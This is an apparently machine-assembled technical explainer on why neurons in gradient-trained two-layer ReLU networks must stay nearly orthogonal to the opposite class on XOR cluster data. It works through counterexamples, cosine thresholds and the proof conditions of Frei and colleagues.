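# Why a neuron must be nearly orthogonal to the opposite class: spurious weight directions in gradient-trained ReLU networks

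## What are the network, the data and the directions its neurons learn?

A neural network classifies an input by passing it through units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the input by its own list of weights and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. A neuron's weights form a vector, and the direction of that vector determines which inputs the neuron responds to. A neuron can respond to every example of the cluster it should detect even when much of its weight vector lies along a direction that belongs to the other class. This surplus is a spurious direction, and it can flip the network's answer.

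*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds a good classifier in a deliberately small setting, with one layer of neurons and four clusters of data. The proof depends on keeping a large set of neurons nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the opposite class.

### The network

The network has m neurons and produces a single number:

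f(x) = Σ_j a_j φ(⟨w_j, x⟩), with φ(t) = max(0, t).

The input x and the weight vector w_j of neuron j are both lists of d numbers. Their inner product ⟨w_j, x⟩ multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results. The function φ, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is therefore "on" for x when w_j and x make an angle of less than 90 degrees, and "off" otherwise. The output weight a_j multiplies the neuron's response before it enters the sum, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1.

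Frei and colleagues fix half of the output weights at +1/√m and the other half at −1/√m, and train only the vectors w_j. This simplification permanently divides the neurons into two groups. A positive neuron, with a_j > 0, can only raise the output, which favors label +1, while a negative neuron can only lower it. If a positive neuron is on for an example with label −1, it pushes the output in the wrong direction by an amount proportional to ⟨w_j, x⟩.

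### XOR cluster data

The data come from four equally likely clusters. Two are centred at +μ1 and −μ1 and have label +1; the other two are centred at +μ2 and −μ2 and have label −1. The vectors μ1 and μ2 are orthogonal. Each example is its cluster's mean plus random noise.

Frei and colleagues give the means length 1 and assume that an example's typical distance from its mean, about σ√d, is well below 1, where σ² is the variance in each direction. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, fix the variance at 1 and make the means long, with a lower signal-to-noise ratio overall. Both groups also add label noise by flipping a fraction of the training labels. The examples that keep their true labels are called clean.

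XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies the version of the data in which this connection is easiest to see. Every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, which equals +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ. In those two coordinates, the positive examples are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the negative examples are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

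A linear classifier without a bias term predicts the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩ for some fixed vector θ. Two lines show that it cannot beat a coin toss here:

1. The mirror image −x of an example is exactly as likely as x, and has the same label.
2. Since ⟨θ, −x⟩ = −⟨θ, x⟩, the classifier gives x and −x opposite answers, so it is right on one and wrong on the other.

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, use this argument for a related problem in which one part of the input holds the signal and another part holds noise. The argument also applies to the four clusters whenever the spread around the means is symmetric, as it is for Gaussian clusters.

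The words "without a bias term" matter because, with one, the rule "predict +1 when ⟨μ1, x⟩ exceeds ½" gets three of the four clusters right, or 75% (own calculation, with every example exactly on its cluster mean). Even with a bias term, no linear classifier gets all four right. The function ⟨θ, x⟩ + b averages to b over both the pair ±μ1 and the pair ±μ2, so it cannot be positive on both members of the first pair and negative on both members of the second. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits the observation that no straight line separates the XOR points to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who published *Perceptrons* in 1969.

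This failure is much of the problem's appeal. *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) notes that when no linear boundary separates the class means, only a multi-layer network can even express a good classifier. The network has to build features, meaning quantities computed from the input that a final weighted sum can use, and a theorist can study this process by tracking only two directions. Glasgow calls XOR one of the simplest test-beds that still has the core difficulties of analysing neural network training. Random starting weights lie near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, and methods with fixed features learn inefficiently. On Glasgow's data, the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which the network's features barely move from their random start, needs on the order of d² examples. Glasgow proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network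 needs only about d, up to logarithmic factors. For a thousand coordinates, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Four neurons that solve the problem

A good classifier for these clusters asks whether the input lies more along the μ1 axis or more along the μ2 axis, and ignores which end of the axis it is on:

f_ideal(x) = |⟨μ1, x⟩| − |⟨μ2, x⟩|.

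An absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, |t| = φ(t) + φ(−t), so this function is itself a small network:

f_ideal(x) = φ(⟨μ1, x⟩) + φ(⟨−μ1, x⟩) − φ(⟨μ2, x⟩) − φ(⟨−μ2, x⟩).

It has two positive neurons, with weights +μ1 and −μ1, and two negative ones, with weights +μ2 and −μ2. At each cluster mean exactly one of the four responds (the means have length 1):

| Input x | φ(⟨μ1, x⟩) | φ(⟨−μ1, x⟩) | φ(⟨μ2, x⟩) | φ(⟨−μ2, x⟩) | f_ideal(x) | True label |
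|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +μ1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −μ1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +μ2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −μ2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) describes this as the smallest optimal network for the task. A wider network can compute the same function. With output weights of ±1/√m, it does so if a quarter of its neurons are positive with weights 4μ1/√m, a quarter are positive with weights −4μ1/√m, and the remaining half are negative, split equally between weights 4μ2/√m and −4μ2/√m (own calculation, for m divisible by four).

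Trained networks do end up near it. Frei and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons on 5,000 two-dimensional examples with 15% of the labels flipped. After 3,000 steps, a simple decision boundary separated the four clusters. The network gave every example its true label, including those with flipped labels.

### One step of gradient descent

Training needs a score for how bad the current answers are. The logistic loss of an example with label y is ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y f(x) is the margin, positive when the prediction is right. The loss is large for a confidently wrong answer and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Gradient descent averages it over the n training examples and moves every weight vector a small distance in the direction that lowers the average fastest. For neuron j, Xu and colleagues write the step as

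w_j(t+1) = w_j(t) + (α a_j / n) Σ_i g_i φ′(⟨w_j(t), x_i⟩) y_i x_i.

Here α is the step size, and φ′ is 1 if example i switches the neuron on and 0 otherwise, so only examples that switch the neuron on change its weights. Each of them adds a multiple of x_i with the same sign as a_j y_i. A positive neuron therefore moves toward these examples if they are labelled +1 and away from them if they are labelled −1, and a negative neuron does the reverse. An example with a flipped label moves the neuron in the wrong direction.

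The remaining factor, g_i = 1/(1 + exp(y_i f(x_i))), scales the example's contribution to the sum. It is ½ when the network's output is zero, about 0.12 when the margin y_i f(x_i) is 2, and about 0.88 when the margin is −2. Examples that the network already classifies correctly by a large margin therefore contribute little.

The first step has a particularly clean form. The starting weights of Frei and colleagues are tiny, so the output is close to zero and every g_i is close to ½. The spread is small as well, so each example is nearly its cluster mean. Up to small errors, the change in w_j is then

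(α a_j / 2n) [ (N₊₁ − N₋₁) μ1 + (N₊₂ − N₋₂) μ2 ],

where N₊₁ is the sum of the labels of those examples around +μ1 that switch the neuron on, N₋₁ is the same sum for −μ1, and N₊₂ and N₋₂ are the sums for +μ2 and −μ2.

In an invented example (own calculation, with no label noise and the small errors ignored), each cluster has 100 examples, and a positive neuron happens to be on for 60 examples around +μ1, 40 around −μ1, 55 around +μ2 and 45 around −μ2. The sums are 60, 40, −55 and −45, and the step is α a_j (0.025 μ1 − 0.0125 μ2). The neuron has moved toward +μ1, as it should, but it has also gained a component along −μ2 half as large. This is because it was on for slightly more examples around +μ2 than around −μ2, so the examples around +μ2 pushed it away more strongly. Because the starting weights are so much smaller than the step, this mixture is nearly all of the neuron's new weight vector.

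### Own class, opposite class and the rest

To follow what happens to such a neuron, Glasgow splits its weight vector into perpendicular pieces. For a positive neuron, with means of length 1, the split is

w = ⟨w, μ1⟩ μ1 + ⟨w, μ2⟩ μ2 + w_rest.

The piece along μ1 is the own-class component and the piece along μ2 is the opposite-class component. For a negative neuron, the two names are swapped. The remainder, w_rest, is perpendicular to both means. Glasgow's formulas have an extra factor of ½ because the means there have length √2. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) uses the same split with unit-length directions. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use this split, but add a piece for a shortcut feature, an extra input coordinate that usually agrees with the label but does not determine it.

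At random initialisation, almost all of a neuron's squared weight length is in w_rest. A random direction in d dimensions has on average only 2/d of its squared length in the plane of μ1 and μ2, which is 2% when d is 100 (own calculation). Yet only the part in that plane contributes to ⟨w, μ1⟩, the own-class coordinate of a positive neuron, and ⟨w, μ2⟩, its opposite-class coordinate. The remainder, w_rest, affects only how the neuron responds to the spread of the examples around their means.

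So one can draw each neuron as an arrow in a flat picture, with μ1 running across the page and μ2 up it. This is the positive neuron from the example above, after its first step:

```
                     +μ2
                  (label −1)
                      |
                      |
                      |
    −μ1 --------------o-------------- +μ1
 (label +1)           |\___        (label +1)
                      |    \___
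                      |        ↘ w
                      |
                     −μ2
                  (label −1)
```

The neuron is on for every point on the arrow's side of the line through the centre o perpendicular to the arrow. In the ideal network, a positive neuron's arrow lies along the μ1 axis, so this line is the μ2 axis, which runs through the middle of both negative clusters. The neuron is then on for about half of the examples in those clusters, but only weakly, because only their random spread activates it. Braun and Imaizumi plotted a network's neurons this way during training and found that the arrows gathered along four directions, with positive neurons on ±μ1 and negative ones on ±μ2. Frei and colleagues formalise this tendency in two conditions. Neuron alignment concerns which clusters switch a neuron on, and almost-orthogonality limits the neuron's opposite-class component.

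The arrow in the drawing tilts about 27 degrees below the axis. A neuron pointing in this direction responds twice as strongly to +μ1 as to −μ2, and it is off at the other two means. The true label at −μ2 is −1, but this neuron still adds to the output there, so the prediction is right only if the negative neurons outweigh it.

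## How can neurons that recognise their own class still give the wrong answer?

The tilted neuron in the drawing above switches on and off at ±μ1 as an ideal positive neuron would, and its fault appears only at −μ2. Checking only the two positive clusters would therefore miss the fault, even if the neuron's opposite-class component were a hundred times as large as its own-class component. A network of such neurons can misclassify half of the clusters, or all of them.

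### The neuron alignment condition

Frei and colleagues use a check of this kind as one of the two conditions in their proof. They first sort the neurons by their random starting weights. A positive neuron belongs to J₊₁ if its weights lean toward +μ1, and to J₋₁ if they lean toward −μ1. Negative neurons form J₊₂ and J₋₂ in the same way. A cosine of a small constant divided by √d is enough to place a neuron in a set, and since chance alone produces cosines of about 1/√d, nearly every neuron falls into one of the four sets.

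Neuron alignment holds at a given training step if every neuron j in J₊₁ meets two requirements, and the neurons in the other sets meet the matching ones for their own clusters:

1. ⟨w_j, x_k⟩ > 0 for every training example x_k around +μ1, so the neuron is on for its whole cluster.
2. ⟨w_j, x_k⟩ ≤ 0 for every training example x_k around −μ1, so the neuron is off for the whole mirror-image cluster.

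The condition does not depend on labels, so examples with flipped labels count like any others. A single missed example violates it. Random starting weights violate it because their alignment with the cluster mean, about 1/√d, is too weak to outweigh the spread of the examples around that mean. But the condition constrains only the sign of a neuron's response, and for a positive neuron it covers only the clusters at +μ1 and −μ1. It does not restrict the neuron's response to the clusters at ±μ2.

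This gap matters at one particular step of the proof. To show that the network is right at +μ1, Frei and colleagues split its output there, leaving aside the few neurons outside the four sets, into three sums:

f(μ1) = Σ_{j in J₊₁} a_j φ(⟨w_j, μ1⟩) + Σ_{j in J₋₁} a_j φ(⟨w_j, μ1⟩) + Σ_{j in J₊₂ or J₋₂} a_j φ(⟨w_j, μ1⟩).

Alignment ensures that every neuron in the sum over J₊₁ is on and increases the output, and that every neuron in the sum over J₋₁ is off and contributes nothing. The remaining sum is the negative neurons' contribution at a positive cluster. Its terms are all zero or negative, and alignment doesn't limit how negative they can be, so the proof needs almost-orthogonality to bound them.

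### A network that is aligned and wrong

Frei and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network whose positive neurons are badly contaminated. Half of them are proportional to μ1 + 100μ2 and the other half to −μ1 − 100μ2. The negative neurons are flawless, half proportional to μ2 and half to −μ2. As in the ideal network, each group's ReLUs combine into an absolute value, so the whole network behaves like

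f(x) = |⟨μ1 + 100μ2, x⟩| − |⟨μ2, x⟩|.

Every neuron passes the alignment check at the cluster means. A neuron with weights μ1 + 100μ2 has inner product 1 with +μ1 and −1 with −μ1, so it is on for its own cluster and off for the mirror image. The outputs at the four means are nevertheless these (own calculation):

| Input x | Sum from positive neurons | Sum from negative neurons | f(x) | Predicted label | True label |
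|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +μ1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| −μ1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| +μ2 | 100 | −1 | 99 | +1 | −1 |
| −μ2 | 100 | −1 | 99 | +1 | −1 |

The network labels both negative clusters +1, so its error on clean data is 50%, the same as for a rule that always answers +1. The network is almost the same as that rule, because its output is negative only where ⟨μ1, x⟩ lies between −99 and −101 times ⟨μ2, x⟩. This region is a pair of thin wedges about 0.6 degrees from the μ1 axis, and the only clusters near it are the positive ones.

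If we replace 100 with a general number c, the output at ±μ1 is 1 for every c. The output at ±μ2 is |c| − 1, which has the correct negative sign only when |c| < 1. At the threshold, |c| = 1, the output at ±μ2 is zero and a positive neuron makes an angle of 45 degrees with both axes.

| c | Output at ±μ1 | Output at ±μ2 | Clusters classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | all four |
| ½ or −½ | 1 | −½ | all four |
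| 1 or −1 | 1 | 0 | two, with a tie on the others |
| 2 or −2 | 1 | 1 | two |
| 100 or −100 | 1 | 99 | two |

The neuron in the drawing has c = −½. If all the positive neurons looked like it or its mirror image, the network would still classify the negative means correctly, but with half the margin of the ideal network. The column for ±μ1 is the same for every c, so testing only on positive examples would not distinguish a harmless c from one that makes the network misclassify the negative means.

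### When the example really is aligned

The alignment condition concerns every training example, and examples scatter around their means. Frei and colleagues do not work out how much scatter their example can bear, but the calculation is short. For an example x = μ1 + z, where z is the noise, a neuron with weights μ1 + 100μ2 receives the input

⟨w, x⟩ = 1 + ⟨μ1, z⟩ + 100⟨μ2, z⟩.

The neuron's large opposite-class component multiplies the noise along μ2 by 100. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, the input has mean 1 and standard deviation σ√10,001, or about 100σ. The neuron is off whenever the noise carries this input below zero. For Gaussian clusters the shares are as follows (own calculation):

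| σ | Standard deviation of the neuron's input | Share of its own cluster for which the neuron is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | practically none |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.14 | 14 | 47% |

At σ = 0.001 the mean input lies ten standard deviations above zero, so the example is a case of alignment. At σ = 0.01 the neuron misses about one example in six and, by symmetry, wrongly activates on about one in six around −μ1, so alignment fails. The last row uses the noise level of the two-dimensional data on which Frei and colleagues trained their 500-neuron network. At that level, a neuron with these weights would do little better than chance on its own cluster.

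The counterexample needs tight clusters, which the theorem allows. It assumes σ√d ≤ 1/C for a constant C that can be as large as the proof requires. With high probability, every training example then lies within C₁σ√d of its cluster mean along each axis, for another fixed constant C₁. The neuron's input on its own cluster is at least 1 − 101C₁σ√d, which is positive once C exceeds 101C₁ (own calculation). The assumptions on the data therefore do not rule out an aligned network that gives the wrong answer.

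Measured by cosine, however, the same neuron is nearly orthogonal to μ1. Its cosine with μ1 is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01, an angle of 89.4 degrees. A random vector in 10,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about that size. The neuron's cosine with μ2 is 0.99995, so its direction makes it a nearly perfect detector of +μ2, a negative cluster, but it has the wrong output weight for that cluster.

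For means of length 1 and Gaussian noise, the chance that a neuron misses an example of its own cluster depends only on the ratio of its cosine with the cluster mean to σ, so a cosine of a few σ is enough to pass the sign test on nearly all examples. In very clean data, neuron alignment is therefore easy to achieve and gives little information about the neuron's direction.

A guaranteed minimum for the cosine would help only if it were high enough. Frei and colleagues prove a minimum of 1/(16C₂) after one training step, but the constant C₂ is greater than 1, so this minimum is below 0.0625. A neuron μ1 + cμ2 can satisfy it with c above 15 (own calculation), while the network above already fails beyond c = 1. Frei and colleagues therefore warn that alignment after the first step is "not sufficient to guarantee generalization", meaning correct answers on new data.

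### The same failure with neurons of equal length

One objection to this example is that the network may fail mainly because its two groups of neurons are out of balance, rather than because of the direction of the positive neurons. The contaminated positive neurons are about 100 times as long as the negative ones, and a long weight vector produces a large response in any direction it has a component in.

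The objection is partly right. Shrinking the positive neurons to length 1 while keeping their direction changes the output to 100/√10,001 − 1, or about −0.00005, at ±μ2 and to 0.01 at ±μ1. All four means are then on the correct side, though barely. At σ = 0.01, noise would still push about 31% of the examples in every cluster across the boundary (own calculation), while at σ = 0.001 almost none would cross. If the pure negative neurons have the same length as the positive ones, no amount of tilt in the positive neurons produces a wrong answer at a cluster mean, because a unit vector's component along μ2 can't exceed 1.

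The failure returns, and gets worse, when both groups are contaminated. In the following variant (own calculation), every neuron has length √5:

- the positive neurons are μ1 + 2μ2 and −(μ1 + 2μ2), in equal numbers;
- the negative neurons are μ2 + 2μ1 and −(μ2 + 2μ1), in equal numbers.

Each neuron has inner product 1 with its own cluster mean and −1 with the mirror image, so all of them are aligned by sign. The network computes |⟨μ1 + 2μ2, x⟩| − |⟨μ2 + 2μ1, x⟩|:

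| Input x | Sum from positive neurons | Sum from negative neurons | f(x) | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±μ1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| ±μ2 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

All four clusters come out wrong. The reversal holds for every other input too. Write x₁ and x₂ for the input's coordinates along μ1 and μ2, and replace 2 by c. The sign of |x₁ + cx₂| − |x₂ + cx₁| is the same as the sign of the difference of the squares, and that difference is

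(x₁ + cx₂)² − (x₂ + cx₁)² = (1 − c²)(x₁² − x₂²).

The ideal classifier predicts the sign of x₁² − x₂². For |c| < 1, the contaminated network gives the same label as the ideal classifier for every input, apart from ties, but with smaller margins. For |c| > 1, it gives the opposite label. The neurons' responses to their own clusters do not change as c passes 1.

This variant also produces the problem without the original's extreme weights or nearly noiseless clusters. The noise in a neuron's input has standard deviation √5σ, about 2.2σ, compared with 100σ in the original. A neuron misses about four in a million examples from its own cluster at σ = 0.1, and roughly one in 1,300 at σ = 0.14. Each neuron's cosine with its own mean is 0.45, which is fairly high in a space of many dimensions.

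### The training data expose the fault

Training examples come from the same four clusters as test examples, so the network with μ1 + 100μ2 also mislabels practically every clean training example around ±μ2. Its errors are therefore not overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. Flipping some labels does not change the overall training error. If a fraction η of the labels in each cluster is flipped, the network disagrees with a fraction η of the labels in the positive clusters and 1 − η in the negative ones, which averages to 50% (own calculation, assuming the network gives every example the same label as its cluster mean).

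With no label noise and every example at its cluster mean, the average logistic loss is about 49.7, compared with 0.69 for a network that outputs zero everywhere. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor cannot bring the loss below 0.69, because the two misclassified clusters always raise the loss by more than the two correctly classified ones lower it (own calculation). The equal-length variant has a margin of −1 on every cluster and a loss of 1.31.

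Strong gradients would push a network out of either state, so the example is not evidence that training ends there. Frei and colleagues construct it to show that proving neuron alignment is not enough to rule out these networks. Xu and colleagues found, however, that mixed neurons can fit their training data when the clusters are noisier and higher-dimensional.

### Why pointing away from the other class is not enough

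One remedy would be to require each neuron to correlate negatively with the other class. A positive neuron that points away from the negative examples is off for them, so it can't push them toward the positive class.

For some data, a neuron that aligns with its own class is also off for the other class. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks on orthogonally separable data, where any two examples with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a negative one. They train with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, from small starting weights that meet some mild conditions. After an early phase, some positive neurons are on for every positive example and off for every negative one, some negative neurons do the reverse, and any others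 are off for all the data. The two groups then learn separately, because no example switches on neurons from both.

XOR cluster data violate both halves of the assumption. The means +μ1 and −μ1 share a label but have a negative inner product, and means from opposite classes have an inner product of zero where it should be negative. A more basic obstacle is that +μ2 and −μ2 both belong to the negative class. Since ⟨w, −μ2⟩ = −⟨w, μ2⟩, a positive neuron whose weight vector w has a negative inner product with one of these means has a positive inner product with the other, so it can be off at both only if ⟨w, μ2⟩ = 0.

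Flipping the sign of the contamination therefore does not help in the example of Frei and colleagues. With μ1 − 100μ2 and its mirror image as the positive neurons, the output at ±μ2 is again 99. The sign of v = ⟨w, μ2⟩ disappears when we add a neuron's responses at μ2 and −μ2, because φ(v) + φ(−v) = |v|, the identity that gave the ideal network its absolute values. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. Any nonlinear activation function that scales with its input as the ReLU does is a multiple of the absolute value plus a linear term. For the ReLU, φ(v) = ½|v| + ½v. The linear term changes sign with v, so summing over opposite inputs or opposite neurons cancels it and leaves only the absolute value.

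Replacing the mirror-image pairs with positive neurons that all point away from the same negative cluster removes the positive neurons' unwanted contribution at that cluster but doubles it at the other. With positive neurons μ1 − cμ2 and −μ1 − cμ2, where c > 0, and the same pure negative neurons as before, both kinds of positive neuron are off at +μ2, and the output is correctly −1 (own calculation). At −μ2 both are on with strength c, and the output is 2c − 1. The threshold for an error therefore drops from c = 1 to c = ½. With c = 100, the network gets the other three clusters right but outputs 199 at −μ2.

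This trade-off applies to any network of this form, however its neurons are arranged. Adding the outputs at the two ends of the μ2 axis and applying the identity to each neuron gives

f(μ2) + f(−μ2) = Σ_j a_j |⟨w_j, μ2⟩|.

If the network is right at both means, the left side is negative, so the absolute values |⟨w_j, μ2⟩| must add up to less over the positive neurons than over the negative ones (own calculation, for output weights of ±1/√m). Each opposite-class component in a positive neuron pushes the left side towards the wrong sign at full size, whichever way it points, so two of them cannot cancel.

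The networks here have no bias terms. Adding a bias, a fixed amount b subtracted from a neuron's input before the ReLU, would solve the problem only in mild cases. A neuron with weights μ1 + cμ2 stays on at +μ1 only if b < 1, and it is off at both +μ2 and −μ2 only if b ≥ |c|. Both conditions can hold only when |c| < 1, so no bias works for a neuron with c = 2, let alone c = 100 (own calculation).

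The proof therefore needs a limit on the size of the opposite-class component, whatever its sign. The almost-orthogonality condition of Frei and colleagues bounds the absolute value |⟨w_j, μ2⟩| for positive neurons and |⟨w_j, μ1⟩| for negative ones. Xu and colleagues also measure the opposite-class component by its absolute value. In their account of how a network learns to classify new data correctly, a positive neuron lines up with either +μ1 or −μ1 but must lose its response to both +μ2 and −μ2.

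## How small must the opposite-class component be?

The size of the opposite-class component that one neuron can safely have depends on what the other neurons contribute, because the prediction is a sum over all neurons. The limit is therefore not the same for every network.

### The balance at a cluster mean

All output weights have the same size, 1/√m, so that factor drops out of the comparison. The network labels +μ1 correctly exactly when

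Σ_{positive j} φ(⟨w_j, μ1⟩) > Σ_{negative j} φ(⟨w_j, μ1⟩).

The same inequality, with −μ1 in place of μ1, applies to the mirror-image cluster. At +μ2 and −μ2, the negative neurons must have the larger sum.

The left side of the inequality adds up own-class components, and the right side adds up opposite-class components. A negative neuron's component along μ1 is thus compared with the positive neurons' components along μ1, and its own component along μ2 doesn't affect the comparison. If every negative neuron is orthogonal to μ1, the right side is zero, and one positive neuron that is on at +μ1 is enough to satisfy the inequality. Given alignment, orthogonality is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

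Suppose a network has 200 neurons of length 1, with 50 pointing along each of +μ1, −μ1, +μ2 and −μ2, and one of the positive neurons along +μ1 is replaced by μ1 + 40μ2 (own calculation). At +μ2, the negative neurons contribute 50 in total and the contaminated neuron contributes 40 against them. The network still labels +μ2 correctly, with a fifth of the former margin, although the contaminated neuron's cosine with its own mean is only 0.025. Small components in many neurons can do more damage. If all 100 positive neurons instead have an own-class component of 1 and a component of 0.6 toward +μ2, each tilts by only 31 degrees, but together they contribute 60 against 50 and the network mislabels +μ2.

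No limit on individual neurons can be necessary, for an even simpler reason. If we add one positive and one negative neuron to a correct network and give both the weights 1,000μ2, their contributions cancel at every input, so the predictions stay the same. Theiss and colleagues call neurons that cancel in this way a zero group.

The neurons' lengths matter as well as their directions. Suppose the positive neurons have length r and come in mirror-image pairs tilted by an angle θ from the μ1 axis toward the μ2 axis, while equally many negative neurons have length s and lie exactly along ±μ2. The network classifies ±μ2 correctly when r sin θ < s (own calculation). For the direction μ1 + 100μ2, neurons of equal length only just meet this condition, and making the positive neurons 0.01% longer than the negative ones causes the network to misclassify both negative clusters. With sin θ = 0.1, the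 positive neurons could be almost ten times as long as the negative ones.

Braun and Imaizumi build both considerations into their definition of a "signal-heavy" network. In each heavy neuron, the lengths of the opposite-class component and w_rest add up to at most a small fraction of the own-class component's length, and this fraction shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. The remaining neurons can point in any direction, as long as their average squared length is negligible compared with the network's "block mass". The block mass is the average, over the neurons assigned to a cluster, of the own-class component's length times the size of the output weight.

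### When a high cosine is enough

Since μ1 and μ2 are orthogonal, every weight vector w satisfies

cos²(w, μ1) + cos²(w, μ2) ≤ 1.

A positive neuron that points strongly along its own axis therefore has only a small component along the other axis, relative to its length. How strong must the cosine alignment be to rule out an error at a cluster mean, whatever else the neurons do?

Suppose that all neurons have length 1, that each cluster has N neurons, and that every neuron makes an angle of at most θ with its own cluster mean. The worst case at +μ2 is as follows (own calculation):

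1. The N neurons for +μ2 each contribute at least cos θ in the right direction.
2. The N neurons for −μ2 are off.
3. All 2N positive neurons lean toward +μ2, and each contributes up to sin θ in the wrong direction.

The label is guaranteed to be correct if N cos θ > 2N sin θ, or tan θ < ½. This requires an angle below about 26.6 degrees, which is a cosine above 2/√5, or about 0.894. The cosine threshold cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because the arrangement in the list produces a tie at that value. The tilted neuron drawn in the first section is exactly at this threshold.

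| Cosine with own mean | Angle | Largest possible opposite-class component | Worst-case balance per neuron, cos θ − 2 sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.87 | −1.23 |
| 0.707 | 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 0.894 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 0.71 |

If the positive neurons come in mirror-image pairs, only half are on at +μ2, so the requirement relaxes to tan θ < 1, which is equivalent to a cosine above 0.707.

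Many networks work with much lower cosines. In a high-dimensional space, a neuron may have a cosine of 0.1 with its own mean because most of its length is in w_rest, which has no effect at the cluster means. A neuron whose remaining length lies along the other class's mean can have the same cosine, so a guarantee based on the cosine alone has to require a high value.

Frei and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cosine that is far below 0.894. The bound is already low after the first step, and for later steps it is only e⁻²/256, or about 0.0005.

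### The almost-orthogonality condition

Almost-orthogonality holds up to step τ if, at every step t ≤ τ,

- |⟨w_j(t), μ2⟩| ≤ 3α|a_j| for every positive neuron in J₊₁ or J₋₁, and
- |⟨w_j(t), μ1⟩| ≤ 3α|a_j| for every negative neuron in J₊₂ or J₋₂.

With step size α, one step changes a neuron's component along a cluster mean by at most 2α|a_j|, so the limit is 1.5 times the largest possible one-step change.

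The limit does not depend on the size of the neuron's own-class component. Right after the first step, every neuron satisfies it, even a positive neuron pointing straight at +μ2, because the whole weight vector is at most 2α|a_j| long. In the invented example of a first step, the neuron's opposite-class component was half as large as its own-class component but less than half a percent of the limit. The condition becomes useful later, because the own-class component keeps growing while the limit stays fixed. The next section covers why gradient descent keeps the opposite-class component within the limit.

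Frei and colleagues turn this difference in growth into a margin in their Lemma 4.9. The lemma assumes that neuron alignment and almost-orthogonality both hold from step 1 to step 1/(4α), and it concerns the network at the following step, T = 1 + 1/(4α). For a neuron in J₊₁, the argument runs like this:

1. The weights remain small enough that the output on every training example stays between −2 and 2. The factor g_i, which scales an example's contribution to a step, is then never below e⁻²/2, or about 0.068.
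2. By neuron alignment, every example around +μ1 moves the neuron and no example around −μ1 does. Clean examples around +μ1 make up at least an eighth of the data, and each has an inner product of at least ½ with μ1. Together they increase the own-class component by at least α|a_j|e⁻²/32 per step.
3. Flipped labels and the random spread of the examples around ±μ2 work against this growth. The assumptions on the data keep their effect below half of it, which leaves at least α|a_j|e⁻²/64, or about 0.002α|a_j|, per step.
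4. After T − 1 such steps the own-class component is at least α|a_j|(T − 1)e⁻²/64. Meanwhile no negative neuron in J₊₂ or J₋₂ has a component along μ1 larger than 3α|a_j|.

Nearly a quarter of all neurons are in J₊₁. Putting these bounds into the balance at +μ1 gives, up to a factor extremely close to 1,

f_J(μ1) ≥ α[(T − 1)e⁻²/256 − 3],

where f_J is the output of the neurons in the four sets. The first term in the brackets grows with every step and the second is constant. Since T − 1 = 1/(4α), the right side equals e⁻²/1024 − 3α.

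The step size has to be small for this to be positive. A smaller α requires proportionally more steps, so the own-class component still reaches the same guaranteed size, about 0.0005|a_j|, while the limit on the opposite-class component, 3α|a_j|, shrinks. Frei and colleagues choose α so that 3α is at most half of e⁻²/1024. This requires α ≤ e⁻²/6144, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and therefore at least 11,350 steps (own arithmetic). At this step size, the own-class component is at least eight times as large as the largest permitted opposite-class component. In the plane of μ1 and μ2, each arrow is then within about 7 degrees of its own axis (own calculation).

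### From the means to the examples, and from most neurons to all of them

So far the bound covers only the cluster means. To reach the examples, Frei and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves:

|f_J(x) − f_J(x′)| ≤ ‖W‖_F ‖x − x′‖.

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, is at most 1 when training stops. The output at a training example around +μ1 therefore differs from the output at +μ1 by no more than the example's distance from that mean. The margin at the mean is at least e⁻²/2048. If the cluster is tight enough that this distance reduces the margin by at most half, every clean example has a margin of at least e⁻²/4096, about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. The bound does not depend on the label, so an example with a flipped label also gets a positive output, and the network predicts its true label.

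This bound is conservative even for the ideal classifier. It guarantees correct labels within a distance of ¼ from each cluster mean, but the decision boundary is 0.71 away (own calculation).

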